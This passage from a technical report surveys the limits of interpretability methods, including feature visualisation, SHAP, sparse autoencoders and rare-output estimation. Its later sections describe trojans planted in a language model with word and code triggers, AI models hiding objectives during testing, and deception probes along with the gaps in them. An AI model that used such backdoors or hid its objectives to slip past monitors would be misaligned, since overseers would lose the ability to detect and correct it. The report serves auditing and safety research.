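The theorem is about possible networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined a real one, an unaltered Inception-V1 trained on ImageNet. They reasoned that if a picture explains how the network recognises cats, the network should process that picture much as it processes photographs of cats.

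They made ten visualisations for each of ten randomly chosen classes, using the method from *Feature Visualization*, and excluded photographs that the network had misclassified. They then compared the activations in each layer by rank correlation. To make the layers comparable, they rescaled the result:

similarity = (r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_picture is the average correlation between a visualisation and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_different is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the network processes the visualisation like another photograph of the class, and 0 means it processes the visualisation like a photograph of a different class.

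The similarity was about 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers. In these layers, a "cat" visualisation resembled a photograph of a cat no more than a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose in the last third, as expected, because the researchers had optimised the images to raise the "cat" score. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

Visualisations look odd, and any odd image might have done as badly, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections. One contained new photographs of the ImageNet classes, and the other only objects from outside those classes. In both, photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than the visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of photographs therefore doesn't explain the result, although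 the visualisations may simply be much odder than either collection.

A low score in the earliest layers may not be a fault, because those layers respond to colours and edges, which a picture could get wrong while still showing the right parts of the animal. The low scores in the middle layers are more serious, because a good picture of a cat should contain features the network detects as fur, ears and paws. The experiment covers only class scores, in one network, with a method from 2017. VITAL would probably do better because it matches the activations of real images.

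However, a picture that passes the check can still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check without showing that the unit responds only to the grass.

When an auditor is looking for rare failures, a picture that fails the check might even be a good sign. In the trojan benchmark, a smiley face made the classifier answer "bullfrog". The middle layers would hardly process a picture of a smiley face like a photograph of a bullfrog, so the picture would probably get a low score, even though an auditor would most want to see it. The check is a reasonable test of whether a picture explains how a network handles ordinary images, but an auditor shouldn't use it to discard pictures.

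### Worst cases and typical cases

Both theorems rule out a guarantee that would hold for every model in a class, but they don't show that the methods fail on most trained networks.

For the functions ax + bx², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the score is a + b and the slope at the input is a + 2b. Some are as misleading as g. For instance, x and 3x − 2x² both have a score of 1, but their slopes are +1 and −1, so the random-guessing bound applies to this family too. But if a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the score and the slope have the same sign about 90% of the time. A user who reads a positive score as "rising" is then usually right, but has no guarantee.

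The 90% figure depends on an assumption about how a and b are distributed. Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse the average case for simple polynomials, but real networks get their weights from training, and nobody knows the distribution of functions that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues leave the average case for feature visualisation as an open problem. They point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily learn. How often training learns such functions may depend on the data.

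The experiments in which people predicted a unit's response from its pictures don't contradict the theorem either. People did better than chance, so their way of reading the pictures suited the units in those experiments. The theorem implies only that it would have failed on other units with the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell beforehand which sort of unit a person is looking at. They also note that the task was easier than the one in their theorem, since people chose between two photographs with extreme activations.

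An engineer checking their own network, trained in the usual way, can therefore give more weight to experiments on similar networks than to the theorems. The worst case matters more when an auditor has no reason to trust the network's developer, because a developer can alter a network so that its feature visualisations mislead people while its behaviour on ordinary images barely changes.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation is suitable for exploring a network but not for confirming what it does, and they recommend combining it with other methods. The successes described earlier fit this conclusion. The entrants who named the carrot as the trigger for "drum" could test their guess by running the network on pictures of carrots, and the result did not depend on whether the visualisation was faithful.

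### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The more recent paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a user would have to know about a model for an explanation to support a firm conclusion. It starts with all the models the user considers possible. Learning the output for one input rules out some of them. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it then rules out more of the model's possible behaviour on other inputs. More precisely, there must be a positive chance that, on a random sample of inputs, some set of outputs was possible before the explanation but is impossible after it.

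By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the function is smooth enough to have one. Even a limit on the function's steepness isn't enough, because the slope could be 1 at the input and something else a millionth of a unit away. The user also needs a limit on how fast the slope changes.

With one pixel, the value of such a limit is easy to calculate. If the slope changes by at most β per unit, then at a distance t from the input the output is

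f(x + t) = f(x) + t·f′(x) ± βt²/2

Suppose the output is 1 and the slope is 1 at x = 1. If β is 2, the output at x = 0.9 must be between 0.89 and 0.91. If β is 1,000, it could be anything from −4.1 to 5.9, so the gradient is of little practical use.

A network built from ReLUs has no such limit, because its gradient jumps wherever a ReLU switches on. In the two-input network, the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (11, 10) when x₁ + x₂ passes 1.9. Günther and colleagues prove similar negative results for functions made of straight pieces. A user could instead show that the gradient is constant throughout some region around the input. For the two-input network, that would allow exact predictions wherever x₁ + x₂ is below 1.9, but none in the region with the fault.

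The results for SHAP follow the same pattern. Günther and colleagues study decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. SHAP scores are informative if the user knows a limit on the number of questions in a row, and uninformative if there is no limit.

Other kinds of explanation can be informative even for complicated models. One is a counterfactual, an altered input that gets a different answer. If it is the closest such input, every closer input gets the original answer, which rules out failures within that distance. But in practice, developers find counterfactuals with a search that may miss the closest one, in which case this guarantee doesn't hold.

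Günther and colleagues prove that if a gradient or a set of SHAP scores is uninformative for one input, any finite number of them is too. Each explanation constrains the model only on a part of the input space that can be arbitrarily small, so a flexible model can match all of them and still behave in any way on the remaining inputs. For the two-input network, even a thousand gradient maps of ordinary inputs would be identical to those of a version without the fault.

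The theorem concerns what a user can rule out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future research. The sampling arithmetic from the start of this report already supports one such conclusion. If gradient maps of 300 random inputs all give x₂ a score of zero, the user can be 95% confident that x₂ has a nonzero gradient on at most about 1% of inputs. The real figure for the two-input network is 0.5%, so this conclusion would be correct, but the network would still have the fault.

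Günther and colleagues studied only tabular data and leave other kinds of data for later work. They think people can still use uninformative explanations as a rough guide when exploring data or debugging code. They are more concerned about legal and safety-critical decisions, where people need explanations they can rely on. Even an informative explanation may reveal very little. For example, a gradient counts as informative if it narrows down how the model can behave in a tiny region around one goose photograph, though it reveals nothing about how the model treats a goose with a sticker.

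### When a small score is safe to ignore

Sometimes a guarantee requires only a small change to the method. Researchers often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a dataset and discard features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can go wrong even if the average is exactly zero. Its example is a function of two features, with all the data on a ring. The first feature scores zero at every point on the ring, yet the output clearly depends on it.

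This can happen because SHAP fills in missing features with values from other examples, so it runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as points inside the ring. The model's outputs on those combinations can cancel out the feature's real effect.

The remedy is to calculate the scores on such combinations as well. The user shuffles each column of the data table separately, so that every feature keeps its usual range of values but loses its connection with the others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP score is zero at every point the shuffled data could contain, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature anywhere among those points. They also prove that if the average score on the shuffled data is small, removing the feature changes the output only slightly. The second result also holds for Kernel SHAP, even when it approximates the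 true SHAP values poorly.

Unlike most of the positive results above, this one doesn't require the model to be simple. It shows only whether a feature matters at all, and it relies on testing the model on a wider range of inputs than the data contains.

But a feature with a small average effect can still have a large effect on a few inputs. In the two-input network, the features are already independent, so shuffling makes no difference. The fault adds only about 0.0017 to the output on average, and the average size of the SHAP score for x₂ is below 0.004, compared with about 0.25 for x₁. A user who discarded x₂ would be right that it hardly affects the average output, but it doubles the output at the trigger input (1, 1).

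## Rarely active features in language models

Researchers study language models using much the same kinds of evidence they use for image classifiers. They choose a direction in the model's activations, find the texts that activate it most strongly, and look for what those texts have in common. Much of this work uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations into features that are easier to interpret.

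A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token carries a list of numbers, h, from layer to layer, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this list the residual stream. In Qwen3.6-27B, a model with downloadable weights, it has 5,120 numbers. A single number seldom has one clear meaning, because the model represents more ideas than the list has places. A sparse autoencoder turns the list into a longer one, a, and then rebuilds the original from it:

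a = φ(W₁h + b₁)

h ≈ W₂a + b₂

The Ws are tables of weights, the bs are constants, and φ sets most of the results to zero. Each entry of *a* is a feature. Each feature has a direction v, which is a row of W₁, and is active when v · h is large enough. One autoencoder for Qwen3.6-27B has 131,072 features, of which about 64 are active on a typical token.

To describe a feature, researchers usually take its top-activating passages from a large collection of text and ask another language model to summarise them.

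### Descriptions that fit only the strongest examples

Descriptions of what a neuron responds to can depend heavily on the collection of sentences used to study it. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. The sentences in one collection that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to share a simple theme, but the top sentences from another collection suggested a different one. Each collection covered only a narrow range of the sentences people could write.

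A feature's description can also fail on ordinary text. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They looked for features that were more active when the model got the name wrong. The top feature's published description was "cryptographic keys", with a quality score of 96 out of 100. But the feature was active almost only when John was handing over "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 sentences (93%), compared with 7.5% of the rest.

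The feature pointed to a real fault, though counting the mistakes for each object would have found it too. An auditor who relied on the description would have looked for a problem with encryption. The feature didn't cause the fault, since removing it from the activations lowered accuracy on those sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%. In newly generated sets of sentences, "the keys" still caused failures at least 75% of the time, but this feature ranked first in only one of five runs.

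*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez et al., 2026) measures how much of a feature's activity a description covers. A language model described each of about 500 features of Qwen3.6-27B from the 16 passages that activated the feature most strongly. A language model judge then used the description to pick out other passages that activated the feature. It recognised 71% of them overall, but only 37% of those in the weakest of four activation ranges. If a harmful use of a feature activates it only weakly, the description will probably not mention that use.

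### Writing text that activates a feature

Searching existing text can find only what somebody has already written. Activation maximisation avoids this limit for images by changing the pixels in small steps, but words can't be changed gradually. Older methods for text swap tokens one at a time, which is slow and often produces gibberish.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write the text. The copy receives a direction v, which the researchers insert at a placeholder token in an early layer, and it writes a short passage x. The original model then reads the passage. The score is

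s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ is the original model's activation at token t. The cosine is 1 if the activation points the same way as v and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Only the best token counts.

The copy first learnt from eight million pairs of directions and texts known to produce them. It then wrote eight passages for each direction, and the training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores came from the original model, so nobody had to label anything. Anyone can check a finished passage in the same way, by running the original model on it. This is an advantage over methods that produce a description, which a person or another model has to judge.

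For activations from text outside the copy's training data, the best of eight passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the best match from a search of ten million tokens of web text. In a test on 512 features, the best of eight passages activated the feature 89% of the time and activated it more strongly than any passage from the web text 31% of the time.

The generated passages activated features more strongly than web text did, but they led to worse descriptions. Descriptions based on generated passages covered 38% of the other passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for those based on web text. One feature was active on reports of scientific findings in general, such as newly identified genes. Nearly all of its top generated passages described an analysis that had identified dozens of known compounds, so the description mentioned little else.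 The score rewards only the closest match, not variety. Feature visualisation without a diversity term has the same weakness.

### Features the generator could not activate

The main test of rarity covered 1,998 features, with eight passages for each. For 11.6% of the features, none of the eight passages worked. De Schamphelaere and colleagues then ranked the features by how often they were active in a scan of 60.8 million tokens:

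| Features, by how often they are active | Share activated by at least one of eight passages |
|---|---|
| Rarest tenth | 42% |
| Second rarest tenth | 74% |
| Each of the other eight tenths | 91–98% |

These features are much less rare than most of the failures discussed so far. The ones that the generator never activated had a median of 2,760 activations in the scan, or about one per 22,000 tokens, so a simple search would find plenty of text that activates them. In a smaller test, another language model was given 16 such passages and wrote text that activated 84.5% of the rarest quarter of features, compared with 62.4% for the generator. The generator could not work out from the direction alone what context the features needed.

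Repeated attempts helped less than one might expect. For the rarest quarter of the 512 features, a single passage worked 50% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of eight would succeed 99.6% of the time. The actual figure was 62%, rising to only 76% with 64 attempts. The generator succeeded easily on some features and almost never on others, so an auditor gains little by generating more passages for the same feature.

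The kind of feature mattered as well as its rarity:

| What the feature responds to | Share never activated in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| A position in a template | 37.7% |
| A copy of earlier text | 34.4% |
| Numbers | 27.3% |
| Lists and tables | 25.2% |
| Named people, places and things | 14.2% |
| Particular words | 4.5% |
| Topics | 1.6% |

Attempts to fix the problem made it worse. When the researchers trained the generator on text for features it had missed, it learnt to activate 26 of the missing features in the main test but could no longer activate 304 others.

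A feature may matter only in rare cases, for example if it detects the trigger for a harmful response. If the generator fails to activate the feature, the auditor learns almost nothing about whether it is dangerous. If the generator succeeds, its passage may show the kind of text that activates the feature most strongly and not the harmful trigger. Searching existing text has the sampling problem again, because the collection may contain no example of the trigger. The autoencoder might also have no feature for the trigger, since it learns its features from ordinary text.

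Rare failures are likely to be easier to find if the trigger is a word or topic. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted 48 trojans in Qwen3.6-27B, which each made the model produce a few unrelated words after a trigger. For example, "Norway" led to "rage, hate, destroy". Each trojan was a small addition to one layer, with one direction that detected the trigger and another that produced the response. The researchers gave both directions to the generator.

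| Share of texts that name the target | Generator | Search of existing text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, when it is a word | 69% | 49% |
| Trigger, when it is a three-digit code | 0% | 5% |
| Response to a word | 85% | 2% |
| Response to a code | 21% | 2% |

The generator revealed the responses far better than the search did, but it never produced the right code in 512 attempts. The 69% figure is also generous, because the researchers counted only whichever of a direction's two signs named the trigger more often. Counting both signs, the figure was 35%. They also knew which directions to examine, whereas an auditor would have to find them among everything else in the model.

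### When an interpretation can be certified

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the model, so its features may not match what the model computes. Ladner and Althoff (2026) call any such approximation an "interpretable replacement network" in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Besides autoencoders, they study transcoders, which imitate the computation inside one layer instead of reconstructing its activations.

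They first measured what happens to the 20 most active features when someone rewords a sentence. If A and B are the two sets of features, their overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For GPT-2's autoencoders, replacing one word with a synonym lowered J from 1 to 0.37 on average across the layers, or about 11 shared features out of 20. A full paraphrase lowered it to 0.13, or about five. The features from Gemma 2 2B's autoencoders changed less, with J at 0.78 after a synonym replacement and 0.54 after a paraphrase. In one example, a minor rewording of a request about culturing a pathogen changed the top features to ones about workplace culture. An auditor who read only the features might have let the reworded request through.

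The features might have changed because the model itself did. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the single-synonym changes. And stable features, like stable saliency maps, need not be faithful. Ladner and Althoff therefore also test whether the stand-in stays close to the model. An autoencoder passes for a set of activations if, for every h in the set,

the largest entry of |h − SAE(h)| is at most δ

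where SAE(h) is the rebuilt activation. An attack that searches for a bad case shows that δ can't be below some value. A verifier, a program that calculates with whole sets of inputs at once, proves that δ need not be above another.

The verification result depends on the set of inputs. Suppose one part of a model computes x + 10·ReLU(x − 1.9) and its stand-in computes x. The two are identical for inputs from 0 to 1.8, so a verifier can correctly certify the stand-in with δ = 0 on that range, but they differ by up to 1 for inputs from 0 to 2. Similarly, a certificate for rewordings of an ordinary sentence would not cover any trigger that those rewordings don't contain.

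Ladner and Althoff proved such bounds separately for each layer. In GPT-2's first layer, the autoencoder's typical mismatch was provably below 1, but rewording a sentence changed the model's own activations by about as much. The bounds were larger in later layers, and the attacks confirmed that this reflected a real mismatch and not just loose bounds. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier's bounds as part of its objective cut the proven mismatch by about 90%. But only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20 under every change in the set.

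A verifier can therefore certify an interpretation for one layer and a specified set of activations if it proves that the mismatch is small and that the features persist. Extending this to a whole model would require each layer's possible outputs to fit inside the set that the verifier checked for the next layer. The current sets are too small for that, by a factor of about five in one GPT-2 layer. Ladner and Althoff also point out that even a faithful stand-in may lack a feature for something unsafe.

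### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Another approach is to skip the explanation and estimate how often the harmful output occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

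One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input and q(x) is its probability in the new distribution, then

P(output) = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) · 1 if the output occurs, otherwise 0]

Suppose the output occurs only when a particular word comes first, which normally happens once in a million inputs. The researcher samples inputs so that half of them start with this word. Each input that produces the output then counts as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, and half the inputs produce it, so the average is one in a million, the correct rate. A few dozen runs are enough to estimate it. But the researcher first has to discover the word, which is as hard as the original problem of finding the trigger.

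The other family of methods fits a distribution to the model's activations or scores on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would give the rare output, so it doesn't need to find a failing input. One version splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate if the two parts are independent, but in a real model they may not be.

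Both families beat random sampling, and importance sampling was generally more accurate. But the test was much simpler than real use. The models had one, two or four layers, the output was a single token, and the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens. To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model 4.3 billion times per type of input. The rarest outputs would occur only about four times in those runs, so their reference values were rough.

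*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure can't handle zeros, so they had adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

The best method also depends on which mistakes are worse. Wu and Hilton measured error by

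loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. If p is one in a million, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. Parulekar and Liu developed a method that works much like the subset simulation used to find misleading saliency maps, but on a language model's activations. It beat the method of recombining activations in two of the three models when both kinds of mistake counted about equally, and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the older method could win, because it tended to estimate too high.

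*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from realistic queries instead. For each query in a small test set, the researchers measure the probability, however small, that the model shows the harmful behaviour. They then measure how the highest probabilities grow with the size of the test set. The logarithm of these probabilities roughly follows a power law, so the researchers can extend the trend to many more queries.

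For example, suppose −ln(probability) is 16 for the top 1% of queries and 12 for the top 0.1%. It has fallen by a quarter, so the forecast is 9 for the top 0.01% and 6.75 for the top 0.001%. A value of 6.75 means a probability of about one in 850, for a kind of query that would turn up about once in 100,000. The forecast uses only 1,000 test queries, and the researchers acknowledge that it can be sensitive to which queries those are and that what happens in deployment is partly chance. It also assumes that the trend continues. That assumption could fail for a trojan with an exact trigger, because ordinary queries may show no gradual rise in probability before the trigger appears.

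All these methods need someone to specify the harmful output and the distribution of inputs. They then estimate the probability of that output, which no feature description provides. They don't explain what causes the output, though importance sampling may find inputs that produce it.

### How far to rely on features and probes

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of models, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably show whether an advanced AI system is deceiving people. Nanda had once considered interpretability a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Part of the argument is that the tools have errors and nobody has a correct answer to check them against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside the parts that people can understand. Finally, showing that a model contains no mechanism for deception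 is much harder than finding one, because a researcher who finds nothing may have missed it.

Nanda does not think behavioural testing would be reliable enough either, and still recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. If two checks each miss 20% of deceptive models, only 4% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 20% do when both checks miss the same models. An internal check is therefore most useful if it fails in different cases from a behavioural one, even if it is less accurate.

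Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model hiding an objective during testing can produce the same test results as a model without that objective, so no amount of that testing will distinguish them. They agree that interpretability isn't mature enough to settle the question alone, but they want auditors to have access to models' internals.

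Supporters of interpretability tools cite two successes. In the first, a blind auditing exercise, teams with the tools did much better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data. This shows that such audits can work, but because the teams also differed in data access, it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed. In the second, the AuditBench experiments, the tools' usefulness varied from model to model.

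The second success involved linear probes trained to recognise deception. They caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. Nanda suggests using probes as a first filter, since they take little compute, and running a slower check that takes more compute on the responses they flag. This would reduce the number of responses needing the second check from 10,000 to about 100, but any deceptive responses the probe missed would not reach that check.
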